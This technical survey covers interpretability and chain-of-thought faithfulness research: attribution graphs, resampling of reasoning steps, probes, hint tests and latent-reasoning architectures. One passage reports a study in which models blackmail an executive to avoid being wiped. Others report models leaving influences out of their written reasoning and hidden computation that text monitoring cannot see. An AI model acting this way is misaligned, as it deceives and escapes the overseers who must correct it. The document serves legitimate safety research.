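Two models can write equally good couplets but choose the rhyme at different token positions. Someone who knew only the Haiku result would look for Qwen's choice at the line break, but Qwen normally retrieves the rhyme near the end of the second line.

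### How closely the graph matches the model

The substitute could reach the right output by a different method than the original model uses. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best transcoder for an 18-layer research model, without error nodes or fixed attention, and it chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

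Error nodes force the outputs to match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the mechanisms agree. Changing features in the original model and measuring the effects is a better test. The graph's ranking of how strongly features affect one another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects of disabling them, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In another test, the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A link between nearby layers is therefore better supported than one that spans much of the network.

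The interventions in the case studies are weaker evidence than they may seem. Lindsey and colleagues' procedure blocks a change's indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so features below that layer respond as the graph predicts whether or not the graph is right. They also usually change whole groups of features and use the layer where the effect is largest. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin", because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

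Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the depth of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 links to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any gradual build-up in the original model, so the number of links in a graph can't be used to count the model's serial steps.

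Error nodes hide another part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much remains visible. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens. One of their example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a newer way to train transcoders, reports 0.90 and 0.62 over 100 prompts.

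The replacement score is lower because gaps multiply along a path. If 90% of every node's input is visible, only 59% of the influence is still traceable after five links. In the worst cases, almost none of the influence is traceable. For example, when a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

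The published examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present the successes. A successful case shows that a mechanism exists in that model, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed it.

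### Why the model read a position

The basic method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the source position.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly includes a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt".

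Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. Each layer has several attention heads, which choose what to read independently. Before the softmax function turns scores into weights, the score that a head gives to position k when reading from position q is

score = h_qᵀ · W_QK · h_k

where W_QK is a matrix specific to that head. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. Three features at one position and four at the other give 12 terms, plus terms for constants and errors. A researcher can sort these terms by size and see which pairs drew the head's attention.

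The researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information moving between two features ten layers apart can go through any head or bypass them all at each layer. That gives 33¹⁰ routes, or about 1.5 quadrillion, even ignoring the choice of positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking down the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, effects through the feed-forward steps are then no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the particular prompt.

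For the Sally text, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on where between 3% and 10% of the heads attended. The model then predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

They also gave Haiku yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features these heads used changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear evidence that the model worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. The check happened in the computation of where the heads attended, so a graph with fixed attention would have missed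 the main step.

Attribution graphs still leave some things unexplained. Positions share a fixed amount of attention, so a head may attend to one position mainly because the others scored low, and researchers have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features guide Haiku's choice in a multiple-choice question, but they could not fully trace how the model had recognized the correct answer because of error nodes.

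Later tools address parts of the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into contributions from interpretable features and measures how much remains unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating attention heads.

### Joining graphs across generated tokens

Even with attention included, each graph explains only one output token. In the four-layer grid from the start, the graph for token C covers all four columns that feed into it, so it can show a result that reached C through the cache. But tokens A and B appear in it only as embeddings at the bottom of their columns, with no inputs. To find out why the model wrote A, an investigator has to build a separate graph.

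Graphs for different tokens can overlap. For example, the "rabbit" features at the line break appear in the graphs for both "like" and "rabbit". Because of the causal mask, a researcher can calculate the edges into these features once and use them in both graphs.

When the model passes on a result by writing it down, the token it writes is the output of one graph and an input to the next. No measured edge connects the two graphs. The earlier graph can show why the token was probable, but not the random draw that selected it. It also measures gradual influences on the token's probability, while in the next graph the token is simply present or absent. Multiplying an influence from the first graph by one from the second therefore doesn't give the effect of an early feature on the final answer.

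Explaining every token of a 10,000-token solution would take 10,000 graphs. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, the last graph would start with about 2.35 million features, and calculating all its edges would take one backward pass per feature. Ameisen and colleagues can avoid much of this work by calculating edges for only the most influential nodes, but a person still has to interpret the resulting graph.

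The gaps also compound when an answer depends on a chain of written results that takes several graphs to follow. If each graph traces 61% of the influence on its output back to its input tokens, five graphs in sequence would trace only about 8% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. This figure is rough because the gaps may be larger or smaller at the tokens that matter.

Investigators can instead choose a few important tokens. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a written solution in which Haiku already had a target answer, and found that the model had worked backward from that answer to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. This approach works when a particular token reveals the behaviour. For a hidden goal that slightly affects many words, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a residual stream direction that represents a general action, such as refusing,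 though few researchers have tried this.

Most methods for longer outputs trace influence between tokens instead of features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) estimates how much each token directly influenced every generated token after it, then passes that influence back through the intermediate tokens. Suppose an answer depends 30% on one number in the prompt and 70% on a generated subtotal, which depends entirely on a second number in the prompt. A method that counts only direct influence would attribute 30% of the answer to the prompt. Passing the influence back attributes the other 70% to the second number.

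*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues) addresses the same problem and also aims to reduce the computation required, which in existing methods grows with the square of the number of tokens to explain. Its method, FlashTrace, analyzes a whole span of output at once and then traces the influence back through the written reasoning. The paper reports that FlashTrace is more than 130 times faster than earlier methods.

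These maps cover long texts, but their nodes are all tokens. In the couplet, they could show that "grab it" influenced "like", but they have no node for the "rabbit" that Haiku had represented at the line break but not yet written. An investigator could use a token map to find an influential step, then build an attribution graph for that step. This would shorten the search, but it wouldn't supply the missing edges between the features that produced one token and those that produced the next.

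## Testing which written steps the answer depends on

Token maps and attribution graphs both describe text the model has already written. To find out which steps mattered, researchers can also edit the text, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

### Why one rerun isn't enough

A forward pass produces the same vectors each time it runs on the same text, so a single patched run shows what a patch does. A written solution, however, is only one of many the model could have sampled. If someone deletes the fifth sentence and the answer changes, the cause may be the deletion or a different word sampled later. Researchers therefore generate many continuations from the same point and compare how often each answer occurs.

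Gradients can't replace these reruns, because a sampled token can't change gradually. A different token changes what the model writes next, so the effect of a sentence includes the effects of the sentences it leads to.

Later sentences can also undo an edit. Suppose a model has to work out how many pens a shop has left after selling 7 from 3 boxes of 12. It writes "Three boxes hold 36 pens", subtracts 7 and answers 29. A researcher cuts the solution just before the sentence about the 36 pens and has the model continue 1,000 times. Suppose the model writes that sentence again immediately in 700 runs, later in 250, and never in 50.

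| Runs | Number | Correct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 1,000 | 98% | – |
| All runs after the cut | 1,000 | 94% | 0.03 |
| Only those where the next sentence says something else | 300 | 85% | 0.18 |
| Only those where 36 never appears | 50 | 20% | 2.63 |

The last column compares the answers in each row with those in the first row:

D = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is how often answer a comes up after the cut, q(a) is how often it comes up with the sentence in place, and D is 0 when the frequencies are the same. (The example counts only right and wrong answers.)

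Over all the runs, removing the sentence has almost no effect, because the model nearly always writes it again. The last row shows that the answer still depends on the 36, but this row can be misleading, because a run that never mentions 36 may have gone wrong earlier in some other way. In that case, the earlier error caused both the missing sentence and the wrong answer.

### Cutting the chain short and adding mistakes

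In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of the tests that later work builds on. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

In the first test, the researchers cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a TV and 24% of those owned at least four. With 24% changed to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

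The first two columns of numbers below are roughly the average chance that the edit changed the answer.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
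| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the answer was nearly always determined before the chain of thought began. On the algebra problems, removing the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with dots, and the model was no more accurate than with no chain. When they paraphrased the chain instead, accuracy stayed about the same. For that model, the benefit came from the chain's content and not from extra positions or a code hidden in the wording, though some newer models do gain from filler tokens. In further tests, larger models depended less on the chain than smaller ones on most tasks.

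### Needed, used and faithful

People often treat three findings about a chain of thought as if they were the same:

- The text is needed if the model does worse without it.
- The text is used if changing it changes the answer.
- The text is faithful if it says what the model computed to reach the answer.

The LogiQA results show that a model's answer can depend on the chain even when the chain doesn't make it more accurate. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the chain, but cutting the chain short often changed the answer.

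A model can also need and use text that isn't faithful, like the disguised Catalan numbers, which the model relies on but a reader would misunderstand. Conversely, a model could compute an answer in its layers and then write an accurate account of how it did so, without the account affecting the answer. Researchers call such an explanation post-hoc reasoning. Lanham and colleagues point out that it may still be faithful, though there is less reason to expect that.

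Need is also ambiguous, but replacing a chain with filler of the same length distinguishes a need for positions from a need for content.

Editing tests can show that a model uses the text, but they can't show on their own that the text is faithful to the model's computation, because they only compare the text with the answer.

### Resampling from each sentence

Reasoning models write much longer chains than the model in the 2023 study. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote to ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The researchers chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, because a sentence can't change the odds of success much if the model always succeeds or always fails.

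They measured each sentence in two ways. For forced-answer importance, they interrupted the model before and after the sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. For counterfactual importance, they let the model finish its solution 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, and left out the runs in which the model replaced it with a sentence that meant much the same. This corresponds to the row with 300 runs in the pen example.

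Different sentences scored highest on the two measures. Calculations mattered most when the model had to answer immediately, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered most when it could continue. A calculation may be essential and still have little counterfactual importance, because the model will do it anyway once it has a plan.

In one of the problems, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. Over the next few sentences, its chance of finishing with the right answer declines. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, and much later the model works out that its first method had counted a leading zero. The forced-answer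 test doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet at that point.

This method takes a lot of compute. Continuing a 4,200-token solution 100 times from each of its 144 sentences means generating about 30 million tokens, if the new endings are as long as the ones they replace.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) account for removed sentences whose content reappears later. Each time the content reappears, they resample from that point, until it no longer does. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then measure the effect of the content's complete absence, as in the last row of the pen example.

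They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their chains include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such sentences barely changed the outcome, even though they read like the motive. In all four models that Macar and colleagues tested, they disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence produced a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

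This finding applies only to the written sentences. A concern for survival could influence the outcome without passing through any sentence about survival, because the emails remain in the prompt and later positions can read them directly. Macar and colleagues also say that their tests can't rule out a difference between the text and the internal representations.

### Edits that the model ignores or repairs

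A sentence written by a researcher may have less effect than one the model would have written itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the blackmail chains. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from another model or a different run of the same model had effects close to zero. When they instead sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some types of sentence eliminated blackmail.

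The sampled sentences refer to the situation and follow from the previous sentence, while the handwritten ones often seem out of place. Earlier studies that used handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on the steps they write.

Current reasoning models also recover from many edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of thought of nine open models at five points. The seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and a paraphrase of the chain so far. After each edit, the model continued eight times. In most settings, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps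 in a row.

The models evidently read the edited text, although the 2023 test would treat an answer that survives a mistake as a sign that the model ignored the text. One model wrote that the Wikipedia paragraph was about slavery and the Civil War, whereas its problem was about a two-digit number. About 15% of sentences in these chains normally express doubt. That share rose sharply after most edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The repairs also made solutions longer. With the Wikipedia paragraph, the increase was between 53% and 665%, depending on the model.

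An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the answer did not depend on the edited step or that the model corrected the edit. A researcher has to read what the model wrote after the edit to tell which. The high recovery rates also apply only to problems that every model had already solved, and a model might not be able to correct a wrong step in a problem it can barely solve.

Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful edit, although it kept the meaning. The paraphrased text contained less than half the usual amount of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. In four of five models, paraphrasing the first tenth of the chain shortened the solution by about 60%. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the models no longer checking their work, which is a simpler explanation than the loss of a hidden code in the original wording. Adding the word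 "Wait" after an edit improved recovery, by as much as 20 percentage points when the edit had inserted unrelated reasoning near the start.

### Attention back to earlier sentences

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including its effects through later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues looked for direct links between sentences by examining the network's internal computations as it processed the text.

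Bogdan and colleagues first averaged each attention head's weights over all the tokens in each pair of sentences. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few earlier sentences. The same heads tended to do this across different problems, and they attended mostly to plans, expressions of doubt and checks, and little to calculations. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones.

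Attention is only weak evidence of importance. Sentences that got more attention from receiver heads tended to have more effect on later text in the resampling test, but the average correlation was 0.22. A sentence's position in the solution also affects how much attention it gets.

In a second test, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed in each later sentence. In the base-16 problem, this linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it notes the conflict with 19. It also linked sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict. These results also agreed only modestly with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures direct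 effects and resampling measures total effects. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training.

### Whether the answer is already there

If a model's answer is fixed early in its chain, the rest of the chain may not affect it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from the first part of a chain: applying a probe to the model's internal vectors, forcing the model to answer at that point, and using a second language model to check whether the text had reached a conclusion.

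On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could tell. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy grew along the chain, where 0 means that they rose together:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
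|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The paper describes the chains on easy questions as performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of these chains. A person with a confident first guess may still check it. The reader was also told not to work out the answer itself, so it had to lag behind on any question the model could answer immediately. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted considerably. Those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty, though they didn't always occur when the prediction changed.

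Probes that read a single token position performed near chance in this study. The successful probe could read every position so far and learned which ones to weight. Someone who examined only the newest position could therefore miss an answer that the model had already represented at an earlier one.

A probe may also pick up a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates by name. They trained two probes on the vector from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time. The other identified the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

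Even near the end of the chain, the final answer was unreadable sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, and readable 86% of the time one token before. On MMLU with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was instead much easier to read than the next candidate. That experiment used a different model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't tell which of these caused the reversal. The result fits evidence from *Reasoning Theater* that models often have the answers to MMLU questions from the start.

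*Why2Speak* (2026) reports another late decision, in a model that decides whether to act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with a score between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the text alone scored about the same. The probe's score reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the probe may only have been detecting what the model had already written.

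Like other probes, these show only that information is available, not that the model uses it. Han and colleagues cite a study by Cox and others that read the model's answers before the written reasoning began, then changed some of them by altering the internal vectors. In those cases, the early representation had a causal role.

### Influences that the text leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, a researcher needs evidence about the computation that doesn't come from the text. One way to get it is to ask the same question with and without a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B when the hint is included, the hint must have contributed to the answer, and a chain of thought that never mentions it has left out part of the cause.

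*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced the answers of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgments. In another 11.8%, the model didn't acknowledge the hint in either place, and someone who also read the reasoning would still miss these cases.

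The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that no explanation lists every influence on a decision, and that we don't expect this from people either. This is a fair objection to calling every omission deceptive. But someone relying on the text to detect a particular influence would still miss the hint, even though it changed the answer.

A planted hint also tests only one kind of omission. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness about hints from faithfulness in ordinary reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary reasoning by looking for solutions that reach an answer through a clearly illogical step without admitting it. The researchers then asked models to grade their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its solutions with a confirmed error, which the paper takes as a sign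 that strong models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of its 56 other solutions, so this is weak evidence that it knew about the real errors when it wrote them.

Macar and colleagues asked how an unmentioned hint affects the answer. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the start of that chain under the question with the hint removed, and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it.

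They call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the model then actually reasons from the biased text. One piece of evidence is that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The pasted chains are weaker evidence because the researchers picked chains that ended in the hinted answer. Such a chain would probably push a model toward that answer even if the hint had not influenced the chain.

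In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical apart from the name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions, but differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted statistically for an average of 77.5% of the gap between candidates with stereotypically Black female and White male names. In both experiments, much of the influence on the model's answer seems to have passed through the text, even though its source wasn't mentioned there. A reader checking the text for false statements might not find any.

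### Separating the text from the cache

The text edits described so far don't show whether later tokens respond to the written word itself or to something else the network computed at that position and stored. Changing a word also changes the cached values computed from it, both at that position and at later positions that attend to it. Blocking attention to a sentence doesn't separate the two either, because later positions access even the words through the cache.

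To separate them, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change only the cached values. The hint experiment could be extended to do this. The researcher first replaces the hint with a neutral sentence of the same length, so that token positions line up, and then compares four conditions:

| Condition | Prompt the model can read | Text of the chain | Cached values for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
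| A | Neutral | Written without the hint | Computed without the hint |
| B | Neutral | Written with the hint | Recomputed without the hint |
| C | Neutral | Written with the hint | Kept from the run with the hint |
| D | With the hint | Written with the hint | Kept from the run with the hint |

The difference between A and B is the effect of the words. B and C have identical text, so any difference between them comes from information the network stored in the cache but didn't write down. The difference between C and D is the effect of reading the hint directly in the prompt.

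Macar and colleagues pasted the chains into the prompt without the hint, which corresponds to condition B. The software then recomputed every cached value, so the increase they found came through the words. Their experiment doesn't measure how much the original cached values would have added.

*MEMENTO* compared the equivalents of B and C for a different purpose. Its models did better with the old cache than with values recomputed from their written summaries, so the cache must have held something useful that the summaries left out. This is good evidence for the second channel in models that can no longer attend to their earlier reasoning. A model that can still attend to all of it may depend less on what the cache adds to a summary.

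## Architectures that pass hidden state back to earlier layers

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through a generated token. Several newer designs also pass hidden state back to earlier layers. These models can keep working on a result without first writing it down, so their text may be a less complete record of their reasoning.

### Which paths each design adds

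In the grid at the start of this report, every step goes up one layer and either stays at the same token position or moves to a later one. Most of the designs in this table also allow one other kind of step. The last column shows how opaque serial depth grows, ignoring constant factors, for L layers of width D and a text of T tokens. For looped models, L counts only the layers in the loop.

| Design | Step it adds | Opaque serial depth grows like |
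|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks | To the next position in the same layer | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought, N vectors | From the top layer to the bottom layer at the next position, without a token | N × L(log T + log D) |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The same, alongside a token | T × L(log T + log D) |
| Looped transformer, r loops, separate cache for each loop | From the top of the loop to its bottom at the same position | r × L(log T + log D) |
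| Looped transformer, r loops, shared cache | Also from a late loop at one position to an early loop at a later one | Up to T × r × L(log T + log D) |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived the formulas for the standard transformer, recurrent blocks and latent chain of thought. The other formulas follow from the same counting method. In all of them, the vectors that a model passes back count as unreadable.

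A recurrent block keeps a running state instead of using attention. At each position it combines the state from the previous position with the current input, so a path of computation can move to the next position without using up a layer. With 64 layers and 131,072 tokens, a path can make up to 131,136 moves, compared with 64 in a standard transformer. But the path can't move down to an earlier layer, so a result from layer 40 never reaches layer 39.

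This bound can greatly overstate the true depth. Many recurrent layers use a linear update, sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + bₜ, in which Aₜ and bₜ don't depend on the state. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to one update of the same form, so a circuit can combine neighbouring updates in pairs. Each round of pairing halves the number of updates, so 131,072 tokens take 17 rounds. Nonlinear updates have no general shortcut of this kind.

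### Feeding back vectors instead of words

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a latent chain of thought. After the question, a special token switches the model into latent mode. The top-layer vector at each position then becomes the input at the next position, in place of a token embedding. After a fixed number of vectors, another special token switches the model back to text.

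An ordinary model has never received such vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. They first train it on full written solutions, then replace the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, using one or two vectors per step. The training objective scores only the text after the vectors, so a vector doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what follows.

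With six vectors, the model runs seven forward passes in a row before it writes anything, so the longest unreadable path is about seven times as long as for an immediate answer. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of invented categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
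|---|---|---|
| Full written solutions | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

The vectors explain little of Coconut's large lead over written solutions on ProsQA, since a model trained through the same stages with nothing in place of the deleted steps did almost as well. On GSM8K, the vectors seem to matter, because they beat pause tokens by ten points, and pause tokens add positions without passing any results back to earlier layers. Written solutions still scored higher than Coconut on GSM8K, but they used 25 tokens on average, compared with about 8 for Coconut.

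The training stages are essential. When Hao and colleagues trained the model to use six vectors from the start, it scored only 14.4% on GSM8K, less than when they trained it on answers alone. Larger models seem to learn the procedure more easily. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied it to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used one round of training per stage, while Hao and colleagues used five to train GPT-2 on logic tasks.

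### Keeping the token and adding the vector

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues developed, still samples a token at every step. It combines that token with the top-layer vector from the previous position:

uₜ = (W_H · hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G · eₜ)

Here uₜ is the new input, hₜ₋₁ is the vector, eₜ is the token's embedding, σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector supplies the content of the new input, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through.

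Training this directly would mean processing one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead run an ordinary pass over the whole text, shift the resulting vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the layers again. Each extra pass trains one more feedback step. In one schedule, 75% of training batches had one pass, 22% two and 3% three. The model stayed stable over 1,000 feedback passes with the three-pass batches, but without them it became unstable when feedback continued for longer than in training.

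Their best model has a billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives its scores after instruction tuning, next to those of standard transformers of the same size. HumanEval and MBPP are coding tests.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
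| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The first two columns of scores are the fairest comparison because they come from the same weights. Feedback raised scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The gain on MATH-500 amounts to 18 of its 500 problems. The comparison with the standard model trained on 400 billion tokens is less fair, because the feedback model's extra passes made its training use as much compute as standard training on 600 billion tokens.

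Feedback also tended to shorten the written solutions when the model had not been instruction-tuned and the prompt contained no worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vectors carried results the model would otherwise have had to write. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the tuning data consisted of solutions written in the ordinary way.

Feedback increases the order of opaque serial depth, but not of total serial depth. Wang and colleagues say that feedback doesn't increase the order of serial depth, because generating T tokens takes about T × L sequential steps with or without it, but this is only right for total depth. In the four-layer grid, tokens A and B divide the 12-step chain to token C into segments of four steps. In a full-bandwidth model, a vector bypasses each token, so there is also a 12-step path that doesn't pass through any token.

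One of their experiments suggests that the trained model uses little of this extra depth. Each generated position needs the vector from the one before, so rebuilding the cache exactly means going through the tokens one by one. But when the researchers instead ran three passes over the whole text, the rebuilt keys and values were within about 1.2% of the originals, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Three passes allow at most 3 × L layer steps, so if the model had been doing a calculation hundreds of hidden steps long, the rebuilt cache should have been much further off. The test covered only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and the model had not gone through reinforcement learning, which might teach it to rely on the feedback more.

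*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) adds more of these routes by passing back both the top-layer vector and the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps. Steps at the same depth or lower can read these outputs at the next position.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends a result back down without moving to another position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It has eight layers: two that process the input (P), four that form the loop (R), and two that produce the output (C). For a text x and r loops, it computes

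e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, ..., r

p = C(sᵣ)

The state s₀ is random, and p is the list of next-token probabilities. Every loop receives the processed input e again, so the text remains available to the model as the state changes. With 32 loops, a pass goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Redwood's approximation gives this pass an opaque depth of roughly 10,700, compared with about 650 for a single loop.

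During training, the number of loops was chosen at random, averaging 32, so the model learned to produce an output after few loops or many. On GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32 (42.1% under more lenient grading). Harder tasks and longer prompts generally benefited from more loops. On a set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops without examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

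Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that goes through the four middle layers only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8% on GSM8K, compared with 9.0% for the looped model. This shows that extra passes help, but the looped model also did far more computation per token, so the comparison doesn't show whether repeating four layers 32 times works better or worse than having 128 different ones.

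A model with a loop may not use it. In an earlier training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were as good after one loop as after 32.

### When loops share cached values

Looping takes a lot of memory if each loop keeps its own keys and values, because the cache then grows in proportion to the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Geiping and colleagues save memory by giving each token a fixed number of cache slots, k, and having loop i read and write slot i mod k. Once the slots are full, later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones.

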